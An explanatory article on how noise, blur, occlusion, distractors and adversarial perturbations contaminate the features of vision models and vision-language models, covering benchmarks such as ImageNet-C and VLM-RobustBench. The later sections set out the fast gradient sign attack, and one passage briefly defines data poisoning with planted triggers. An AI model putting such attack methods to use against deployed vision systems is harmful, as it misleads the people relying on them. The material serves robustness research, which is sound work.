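# Feature contamination of vision models by noise, changed pixels, occlusion and interfering objects

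## How a vision model turns pixels into features, and how these are contaminated

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns an answer, such as the name of an object, the identity of a face or the meaning of a road sign. To reach that answer, it computes features from the numbers, for instance a measure of how much fur-like texture the picture contains. Feature contamination means that something irrelevant to what the picture shows has changed these features, although a person would still give the same answer. The cause can be sensor noise, a passer-by in front of the subject or a pattern that somebody designed to cause a mistake. If a truck hides the whole road sign, the picture no longer contains the information needed to identify it, so the model's failure to do so does not count as contamination.

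Interest in the subject grew out of the laboratory finding that changes too small for a person to notice could turn a network's confidently correct answer into a confidently wrong one. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), which covers work up to July 2021, recounts this finding and reports that natural image degradation also lowered accuracy, often by as much as 30 to 40 per cent compared with clean pictures.

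### From pixels to class scores

A vision model receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with a value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness) in one or more channels. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) describes the steps in a typical convolutional network, the older of the two main designs.

The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels are bright under the positive weights and dark under the negative ones, so each filter responds to one small pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. If the image is n pixels wide and padded with p zeros on each side, a filter k pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time has (n + 2p − k)/s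 + 1 positions across the image. For example, a filter 3 pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time over a 32-pixel-wide image with one zero of padding on each side gives 32 responses per row, so the output is as wide as the input.

Next, the network rescales each filter's responses to a common mean and spread and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). It then keeps only the largest value in each small window, moving the window two positions at a time, which halves the width and height. The following layer applies its own filters to these maps of responses rather than to pixels, so its features cover a larger part of the picture and can combine simpler ones, such as edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. After the last of these layers, the network puts all the values in one list, and a linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those values. The softmax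 function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The filters come from training, which adjusts all the weights step by step so that the network assigns high probability to the correct classes of the training images. The networks that Cavey and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 97.42% of the clean test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 86.92% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

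A vision transformer, the newer design, first cuts the image into square patches, commonly of 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of attention. In each layer, the model compares each patch's vector with those of all the patches, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to give each patch an average of information from the whole image. A small network then processes each patch's result. After the last layer, a linear layer computes class scores from one summary vector, much as in a convolutional network.

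A local change spreads differently in convolutional networks and transformers. In a convolutional network, a changed pixel at first alters only the responses of filters that cover it, and its influence widens from layer to layer. In a transformer, one changed patch can affect all the others in the first attention layer, partly because the attention weights depend on what the patches contain.

Either way, the model chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the model errs when the margin is negative. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so converting them to probabilities doesn't change which class the model chooses.

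A vision-language model (VLM) passes the features from such an image network, usually a vision transformer, to a language model, which combines them with a written question and answers in text. A VLM has no fixed list of classes, but one can still compare its score for the right answer with its scores for wrong ones.

### Four pixels and one feature

The arithmetic of contamination fits into a very small case. Take four grey pixels in a row from the coat of a tabby cat, with values 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and a model that must choose between "tabby" and "plain". Its single filter has the weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so it responds to stripes. The feature comes to 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.45. The model adds a fixed offset of −0.15, which gives "tabby" a score of 0.30, while "plain" always scores 0. The margin is 0.30, and softmax turns it into a probability of about 57% for "tabby".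 (A transformer with two-pixel patches could arrive at the same place: weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.30 for the left patch and 0.15 for the right one, and a final layer adds them.)

Suppose noise now moves each pixel up or down by 0.2, with equal chances. Each move raises or lowers the score by 0.1, and there are 16 equally likely combinations. The moves cancel in six of them, so the margin stays at 0.30. The margin rises to 0.50 in four combinations and falls to 0.10 in another four. One combination raises it to 0.70, and one lowers it to −0.10. Only the last flips the decision, so the noise causes an error in 1 case out of 16.

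An attacker who knows the weights can pick that combination every time by darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4. Each pixel changes by the same amount as it did under the noise, but every change now lowers the margin, which falls by 0.4.

Each of three other changes also lowers the margin by 0.4, from 0.30 to −0.10, and flips the answer. Setting pixel 2 to 1.0 changes a single pixel and fills a dark stripe with light. Setting pixel 1 to 0 represents an occluder, which is anything that hides part of the object, and removes the best evidence for stripes. Setting pixels 2 and 4 to 0.5 and 0.8 represents a distractor, an irrelevant object that adds its own brightness to the picture.

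| Change | Pixels afterwards | Largest change to one pixel | Euclidean size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with chosen signs | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 4 |
| One pixel brightened | 0.8, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One pixel hidden | 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Object added | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 |

A real network is not linear, so no pixel has a fixed weight. For small changes, the gradient of the margin replaces the four weights, because it gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel. This approximation can fail badly for large changes, such as an object that covers a third of the picture, and only an experiment can determine their effect.

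### By chance or by design, at test time or in training

Camera faults can also brighten or hide a pixel, without any attacker. Cavey and colleagues describe hot pixels, which excess electrical charge in the camera makes too bright, and dead pixels, which stay black. A hot pixel in position 2 or a dead one in position 1 produces exactly the numbers in the table, so the model cannot distinguish a broken sensor from sabotage.

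Accidental changes are harmful less often than deliberate ones. A hot pixel in position 1 or 3 would have made the cat look more striped, and accidents can hit either helpful or harmful positions, whereas an attacker chooses a harmful one. Corruption usually means contamination that does not depend on the model, such as noise, blur or compression. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a model err.

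Drenkow and colleagues trace where accidental corruptions enter an image, from the scene to the stored file. The scene contains the object of interest, conditions such as weather and light, and other objects that hide or distract from that object. A sensor records the scene with its own noise and lens distortion, and a rendering step such as JPEG compression may alter the result again. They treat corruptions as rare outcomes of this ordinary process, and adversarial perturbations of limited size as direct interventions on the finished image. An attacker can also intervene earlier, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign before any camera records the scene.

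Contamination also differs by when it occurs. At test time it changes the pixels that a trained model receives, while during training it changes the model itself. Suppose altered training images had left the stripe detector with an offset of −0.50 instead of −0.15. The clean tabby would then score 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, and the model would classify it as plain even though the picture was unaltered. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, makes the same distinction: evasion attacks manipulate inputs in the test phase and leave the model intact, while poisoning attacks act during training and so have long-lasting effects.

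Training data can also be contaminated by accident or on purpose. A collection of photographs from the web will include some that are blurred, cluttered or wrongly labelled without anyone intending it. Deliberate contamination is called data poisoning, and one form of it plants patterns that later trigger an answer the attacker chose. The online reference page *Data Poisoning* uses "contamination" more narrowly, for a relative of poisoning that is usually accidental, rather than for both.

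### How large a change, and how much damage

Experiments limit how much an attacker can change the image. Without this limit, called a perturbation budget, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, which would not test the model's robustness. The columns of the table correspond to the three common ways of measuring this budget.

An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel's value may change. The stripe detector's margin falls most when all four pixels change by the full budget in the harmful direction. Each pixel then lowers the margin by 0.5 times the budget, so together they lower it by twice the budget. A budget of 0.15 therefore reduces a margin of 0.30 to zero, and any larger budget lets the attacker make it negative.

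An L2 budget limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Here the threshold is 0.30, and the attacker reaches it with the same move of 0.15 on every pixel, because the four weights are equally large. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) describes the general rule in an earlier attack model, where the adversary may move a data point anywhere within a ball. The worst move is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes.

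An L0 budget limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (2019) considers an adversary of this kind, which can arbitrarily corrupt a fixed number of input values in every test example. Changing one pixel is enough to get the tabby misclassified, and any one of three of the four pixels would do. (Blacking out pixel 3 only brings the margin down to zero.) In colour images, changing one pixel can change three numbers, so it matters whether the budget counts pixels or channel values. An older variant, also described in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, lets the adversary delete a bounded number of input values. Deleting the most informative values does the most damage, as happened with the hidden pixel.

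How the changes rank in size depends on the type of budget. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 allows the noise with chosen signs but no other change in the table. An L0 budget of 1 allows the single-pixel changes but not the noise. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the reader knows which budget was used.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, use two formulas to distinguish robustness to accidents from robustness to attacks. Corruption robustness is the model's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any perturbation within a small size limit can cause. For the tabby under changes of 0.2 per pixel, the average accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%, and the worst-case accuracy is zero.

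In practice, experimenters report the worst case as robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both with and without a given attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack causes the intended error. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack overturns 60 of those, robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if the experimenter attacked only the 90, or 70% if all 100 count and the model still gets the other ten wrong. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer and got it on 20 of the 90, the success rate is only 22%, although robust accuracy is still 30%.

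Robust accuracy measured under a given attack is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. For example, someone who tested the stripe detector with a single random draw of signs would most likely find no error and might report it as robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new attacks often quickly defeat new defences.

### Three meanings of one term

"Feature contamination", or similar wording, has three meanings. In work on recognising the same person across several cameras, it refers to altered inputs at test time. *Feature Erasing and Diffusion Network for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the effect of other pedestrians pictured beside the person to be recognised. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses it for cluttered background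 and irrelevant content that end up in the extracted features.

Research on poisoned training data distinguishes contaminated features from contaminated labels. "Feature" there usually means an input value, such as a pixel, rather than something the model computes from it. *Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* (2019) compares "attribute contamination" with "label contamination", and *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) considers an adversary who contaminates both features and labels in a bounded fraction of the examples. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) separates attackers who can change only labels, only features, or both. For images, the distinction matters because a person who checks the labels can find contaminated labels but not contaminated pixels.

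*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most recent meaning of the term. It describes a tendency of neural networks to learn background features that are uncorrelated with the label while learning the features that predict it. In this account, contamination can occur without an attacker or a faulty camera, even when every training image is clean and correctly labelled.

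## Random noise, blur and other image degradation

Poor light, camera movement or file compression can contaminate a picture without any attack. Researchers can define such corruption as a procedure, apply it to thousands of pictures and count a vision model's errors.

### Three kinds of noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number n to each pixel value x and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

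x′ = clip(x + n), where n is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s

It imitates the electronic noise of a camera sensor in low light, when the camera must amplify the sensor's own fluctuations along with a weak signal.

Shot noise comes from light itself, which arrives as separate photons. If a fully bright pixel collects λ photons on average, a pixel of brightness x should collect λx, but the actual count varies from one exposure to the next according to the Poisson distribution:

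x′ = clip(Poisson(λx) / λ)

The standard deviation for a pixel of brightness x is √(x/λ), so bright pixels fluctuate more than dark ones. With λ = 25, it is 0.18 at brightness 0.8 and 0.09 at brightness 0.2.

Impulse noise replaces each value x with 0 or 1, with equal chances, with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich give bit errors as a possible cause. The black-and-white version, called salt-and-pepper noise, turns whole pixels black or white. In the colour version, each channel can change separately.

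In the previous section's four-pixel tabby example, a single impulse flips the answer in three of the eight possible cases. Gaussian and shot noise change almost every pixel slightly, and most of these changes cancel out.

### From noisy pixels to a noisy score

How well they cancel follows from a short calculation. A linear feature is the sum of the pixel values xᵢ times their weights wᵢ, so noise changes it by the sum of wᵢnᵢ. This change is zero on average. Because the nᵢ are independent, their variances add up to s² times the sum of the squared weights, and the standard deviation of the feature is

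s × √(w₁² + w₂² + …) = s × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. (The formula ignores the cut-off at 0 and 1.)

The stripe detector has four weights of size 0.5, so ‖w‖ = 1 and its score has standard deviation s. The clean score is 0.30. With s = 0.1, the score must fall by three standard deviations to cause an error, which happens in about 1 in 700 pictures. With s = 0.2, a fall of 1.5 standard deviations is enough, and the error rate is 6.7%. This is close to the rate of 1 in 16 for moves of exactly 0.2 up or down, which have the same standard deviation.

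Features that use more pixels are less affected by noise. If the same stripes and weights continued over 16 pixels, the feature would grow fourfold, from 0.45 to 1.80, but ‖w‖ would only double. At s = 0.2 the feature would then be 4.5 standard deviations above zero instead of 2.25. The later features of a network use large parts of the picture, which is one reason a network can tolerate grain that looks heavy.

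The later layers also turn some of the noise into a shift that does not cancel out. When a filter's pattern is absent, noise makes its responses vary around zero with standard deviation σ. ReLU sets the negative responses to zero, which raises the average to about 0.4σ. If the network then keeps only the largest of four neighbouring responses, the average rises to roughly σ, assuming the four are independent. The filter then responds as if its pattern were faintly present all over the image. Averaging over the image reduces the random spread but not this shift, and the next layer multiplies the shift by its own weights. The rescaling in convolutional networks does not usually remove the shift either, because it uses a mean and spread stored during training on clean images.

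A vision transformer turns each patch into a vector with a linear map, so the same rule gives the spread of each entry. Later layers usually divide each vector by its own spread. If noise adds as much variance to the vector as the picture does, this division leaves the picture's part of the vector at 1/√2, or about 71%, of the size it would have without noise.

### Noise on the object or on the background

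Because the damage depends on the model's weights, noise can also be used to test what the model relies on. If adding noise to one part of the picture does more harm than adding the same noise to another, the model relies more on the first part.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues applied this idea to RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with the object in each outlined by paid workers. They used a mask m, equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, to add Gaussian noise n to each picture x in two ways. One version, clip(x + n·m), had noise only on the object, and the other, clip(x + n·(1 − m)), had noise only on the background. They repeated this ten times per picture at seven noise levels, from s = 0.12 to s = 0.82. All the models classified more than 90% of the clean pictures correctly, so differences in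 their basic accuracy had little effect on the comparison.

Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, compares the accuracy under background noise, a_bg, with the accuracy under object noise, a_fg:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here ā is the mean of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest possible gap between them for that mean. A model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise has ā = 0.8 and an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative RFS means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

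On average the models depended more on the object than on the background, but exceptions were common. Across five models of similar size, noise on the background of ship images often did more harm than noise on the ship. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, had a much lower RFS after training on adversarial perturbations than after ordinary training. RFS was also lower for models trained without class labels, such as CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions. In transformers, RFS rose with the noise level, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention between regions as the corruption gets worse.

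The background is often larger than the object, so the same noise per pixel changes it more in total. Repeating the test with noise of equal Euclidean size in both regions, to correct for this, gave similar results.

### Blur and distortion

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Suppose every pixel of the tabby keeps half its own value and takes a quarter of each neighbour's, with the edge pixels repeated beyond the border. The values 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.65, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.38 (rounded), the stripe feature falls from 0.45 to about 0.13, and the answer changes to "plain". No pixel changes by more than 0.25. Random noise of that size would have strengthened the stripe feature about as often as it weakened it, but blur always brings neighbouring pixel values closer together and so weakens every feature that depends on fine contrast.

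Other alterations move the content instead of averaging it. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions, and frosted-glass blur scatters pixels among their neighbours. Darkening multiplies all pixel values by the same factor, so the pattern remains but at lower contrast. The stripe detector would fail on a very dark picture because its offset is fixed, but a network that rescales its responses can undo much of the change.

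### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard test of these effects is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by altering the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 versions of every picture.

| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light, bit errors |
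| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted pane, a camera in fast motion, a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, an enlarged low-resolution picture, lossy compression |

The test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training, so the rules discourage training on these corruptions, though they do not forbid it. (A later section covers whether training with noise protects a model.) Four other types, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, are available for development.

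Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities of each corruption type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

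A model can improve its mCE just by making fewer errors on all pictures, including clean ones. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's clean error rate first and compares only the increases in error. For example, the clean error rate is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer ResNet-50. If one corruption raised these to averages of 80% and 61%, ResNet-50 would have a corruption error of 61/80, or 76%, but a relative corruption error of 102%, because its error rate rose by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5.

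The real results from 2019 were similar. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Its error rate ranged from 57% of AlexNet's for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. Larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a bigger relative of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

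Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested sequences of slightly altered pictures. When the scale changed a little from frame to frame, a smaller ResNet changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Image classifiers since 2019

The best classifiers now lose much less accuracy to corruption. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, since updated to cover work up to 2024) compares several dozen pretrained networks on the same tests. The best on ImageNet-C was BEiTv2-L, a transformer with 304 million parameters, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its mCE was 28.6% and its relative mCE 29.7%. It classified 87.4% of the clean pictures correctly and 77.8% of the corrupted ones, a loss of about ten points. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 in the same comparison fell from 80.1% to 46.4%.

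This progress extended beyond ImageNet-C. BEiTv2-L had an mCE of 25.5% on a set of corruptions chosen to look unlike the ones in that benchmark, and 33.5% on a set that takes scene depth into account.

Size explains only part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that the mCE fell steadily as networks grew to about 100 million parameters, but only slightly beyond that. Among networks trained only on the ordinary ImageNet, the transformer MaxViT-B had an mCE of 46.5%, compared with 52.9% for a slightly larger ResNeXt-101. Many newer networks were more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but their stated probabilities were further from their real accuracy. For the transformer VOLO-D5, this gap was more than twice AlexNet's.

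### Vision-language models under 133 alterations

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests whether the general knowledge of a VLM's language model can fill in what a damaged picture leaves out. It covers 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Of its 49 alterations, 42 come in low, middle and high severity, and seven, such as mirroring the picture or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings.

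The models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMBench (869 questions in this test) mostly requires looking at the picture. MMMU-Pro (532 questions with ten options each) requires expert knowledge and reasoning. The main results are averages over nine models that answer directly. Results for two models that reason at length before answering appear separately.

Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity settings lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most one point. A few alterations reduced it much more, and these were often not the ones that look worst to a person. Low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered it by only 1.6. The largest loss, 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B, came from enlarging the picture sixfold by interpolation. The table gives the losses on MMBench in percentage points,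 averaged within each family.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement, high | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Reduction in resolution, high | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur, low | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
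| Glass blur, high | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This holds when comparing types of alteration, whose "low" and "high" levels have no common scale. Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 at the low level and 0.10 at the high level, while their shot noise has a scale of 25 at the low level and 5 at the high level. If this scale is the λ of the formula above, even the weakest shot noise moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.14, more than the strongest Gaussian noise does. This may be why shot noise is among the five most harmful low-severity alterations for several models on MMBench, while Gaussian noise is not among the five for any model.

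Within one type of degradation, higher severity usually caused a larger performance loss. The average rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71 on MMBench but only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where the losses were small and chance had more influence.

Some of the on-or-off results also need caution because they may include errors that are not contamination in the sense used here. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, mirroring it by 6.9 and inverting its colours by 10.1. But mirroring swaps left and right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. If a question is about position or colour, the correct answer may have changed, and a model that answers correctly for the altered picture would be marked wrong.

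### How much of the benefit of seeing is lost

A drop of 26 points means little without knowing how many questions a model could answer with no picture at all. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model without images. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and 40.2% without it, so seeing was worth 48.2 points. The relative corruption error (RCE) divides the loss by this benefit:

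RCE = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without image)

Strong enlargement lowered this model's accuracy by 26.3 points, to about 62%. The drop was 55% of the 48.2 points that clean pictures had added to its accuracy.

An RCE above 100% means that the model would do better with no picture than with the damaged one. This happened twice on MMMU-Pro, both times with Qwen3-VL-4B, and Saxena and colleagues call these cases truly adversarial. The evidence for that is thin. The original picture raised this model's score by only 7.1 points, and the alterations lowered it by 7.4. The difference of 0.3 points is one or two questions.

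Longer reasoning did not make up for the damaged features. On MMBench, the two Qwen3-VL models that reason before answering lost 29.5 and 30.8 points when the images were strongly enlarged, about as much as their direct counterparts. On MMMU-Pro, their worst losses were 19.1 and 23.1 points, far larger than the direct models' 7.4 and 8.9. However, the reasoning models had also scored much higher on the clean images, which left more room for their scores to fall.

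### Are image patches to blame?

Most VLMs process images with a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a vector using weights learned from ordinary photographs. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that distortion and resampling do so much harm because they make these vectors unlike the ones the later layers were trained on. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the pixels within a patch, and interpolation changes the patch's fine statistics. Darkening, noise and compression leave the local layout in place, so they should do less harm.

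Glass blur fits this account. Unexpectedly, its low setting did more damage than its high one in all four families. The levels differ only in the amount of smoothing, so both may well scatter pixels equally, with the stronger smoothing hiding some of the scattering. If so, the disturbed local order hurts the models more than the missing detail does.

Other results from the same study fit less well. Inverting the colours keeps every edge in place but still lowered scores by about ten points, though some of that drop may come from questions whose correct answer changed with the colours. Strong shot noise also preserves the layout, but it lowered the scores of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by more than 12 points. Rotating the image by 30 degrees changes the content of nearly every patch, yet it is not among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench.

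The two changes of resolution are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Both involve interpolation, and shrinking a picture to 15% of its size destroys detail that a sixfold enlargement keeps. Yet enlargement lowered scores by three to six times as many points. Saxena and colleagues give the enlargement factors but don't say how they returned the enlarged picture to the size the model accepts. If they cropped it, most of the scene would be missing, and the largest loss in the study would have little to do with patches.

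Networks without patches have similar weaknesses. In the 2019 results, the convolutional network ResNet-50 had its two worst ratios to AlexNet on frosted glass and elastic distortion (85% for the latter). Local distortion therefore seems difficult for learned image features in general. Patches may add to the difficulty, but testing this would require training and comparing VLMs that differ only in the image network.

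### Features that move closer together

Many VLMs get their image features from CLIP's image network or a close relative of it. According to Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Bao and colleagues found an "embedding variance collapse" in such networks, in which feature vectors move closer together, both between classes and within each class, as corruption gets more severe. Erol reports this in one sentence and doesn't give the size of the effect.

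Whether such shrinkage causes errors depends on the point the features shrink toward. Suppose a single feature averages 1.0 for cats and 0.0 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both classes, and the model classifies a picture as a cat if the feature is above 0.5. Both averages are 2.5 standard deviations from this threshold, so the model misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 pictures. If corruption halves every value's distance to 0.5, the averages become 0.75 and 0.25, the standard deviation becomes 0.1, and the error rate stays the same. If it instead halves the distance to 0.2, the averages become 0.6 and 0.1. The cat average is then only one standard deviation above the threshold, so the model classifies about 16% of cats as dogs, though it misclassifies fewer dogs than before.

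In this example, the classes are as distinct relative to their spread as before, so moving the line would repair the damage. Moving it would not help if blur had erased the difference between the two classes. Dividing each vector by its own spread, as described earlier for transformers, would produce some shrinkage of this kind, but how much of the observed effect comes from it is an open question.

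### Compressed models

Phones and robots often run VLMs in compressed form, either as small models or as large ones with weights rounded to fewer bits. Rounding adds small errors to every feature, so one might expect a model compressed this way to tolerate degraded images less well.

Erol tested this with Gaussian blur on SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL, which has 7 billion parameters rounded to 4 bits each. Erol selected 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly when clean. Both models fell to 97% under blur. With three errors each, the test could not have detected a moderate difference between them. Pictures that both models get right are probably also easier than average.

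Erol then ran the Qwen model with 16-bit weights. It scored 97% on both the clean and the blurred pictures, while the 4-bit version fell from 100% to 97%. Erol takes this as a sign that rounding adds sensitivity to blur, but the selection of the pictures could explain the difference more simply. The 4-bit model started at 100% only because Erol had left out every picture on which it failed, and the 16-bit model had no such advantage.

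## Noise computed to mislead a model

An attacker can mislead a model with far smaller pixel changes than random noise would need, because the attacker can compute the most harmful combination of changes, which random noise seldom produces. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that this works mainly because an image has so many values that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the model's score.

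### Chosen signs and random signs

Suppose a linear score has n inputs, each with a weight of size a, and noise moves every input up or down by e. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to lower the score, the changes add up and the score falls by e·a·n. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by only e·a·√n, by the rule from the previous section. The ratio between the two is √n, which is 2 for the four-pixel stripe detector and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

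Suppose each of those 150,528 weights has size 0.001 and the margin is 0.30. A change of 0.004 per value is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the sign of each change is chosen to lower the score, the score falls by 0.60, twice the margin, while random signs typically move it by 0.0016. Random changes would have to reach 0.33 per value, a third of the full brightness range, to cause an error in 1 picture out of 100, whereas changes with chosen signs need to reach only 0.002 per value to cause an error.

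When the weights differ in size, the chosen signs move the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights, and random signs move it by about e times the length ‖w‖ of the weight vector. The ratio of the first change to the second is then smaller than √n. It is about 310 for 150,528 weights drawn from a normal distribution, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

A large number of inputs does not by itself make a model fragile, because the evidence for the correct class can also grow with n. If the tabby's stripes continue over 16 pixels, the margin rises from 0.30 to 1.65, and the attacker needs to change each pixel by 0.21 instead of 0.15. Tiny chosen changes therefore succeed only if the model relies on evidence that is faint in each pixel and spread over very many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, in which a linear model responds to whatever signal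 matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = clip(x + e · sign(∇J(x, y)))

Here x is the picture, y its correct class and J the loss, which training tries to minimize. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss changes with each pixel value, which is that pixel's gradient. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The attacker takes only the sign of each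 pixel's gradient, moves the pixel by e in that direction and clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

For the tabby, the probability of the correct class is 57%, and the gradient of the loss is −0.21, 0.21, −0.21 and 0.21. FGSM with e = 0.2 therefore produces the harmful combination from the first section. Keeping only the signs suits an L-infinity budget, which lets every pixel move by up to e, so even a pixel with a small gradient should move the full amount. Under an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, a variant that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the Fast Gradient L2 method. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

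FGSM could mislead the networks of 2014 in a single step. On MNIST, with e = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average probability of 97.6% on its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered ones. On ImageNet, an invisible change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, misclassify a photograph.

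### Where the linear picture stops holding

FGSM treats the network as linear between the original picture and the altered one. Networks built from ReLU and max pooling are piecewise linear. Their scores are exact weighted sums of the pixels, and the weights change when a ReLU switches on or off or a pooling window takes its maximum from a different position.

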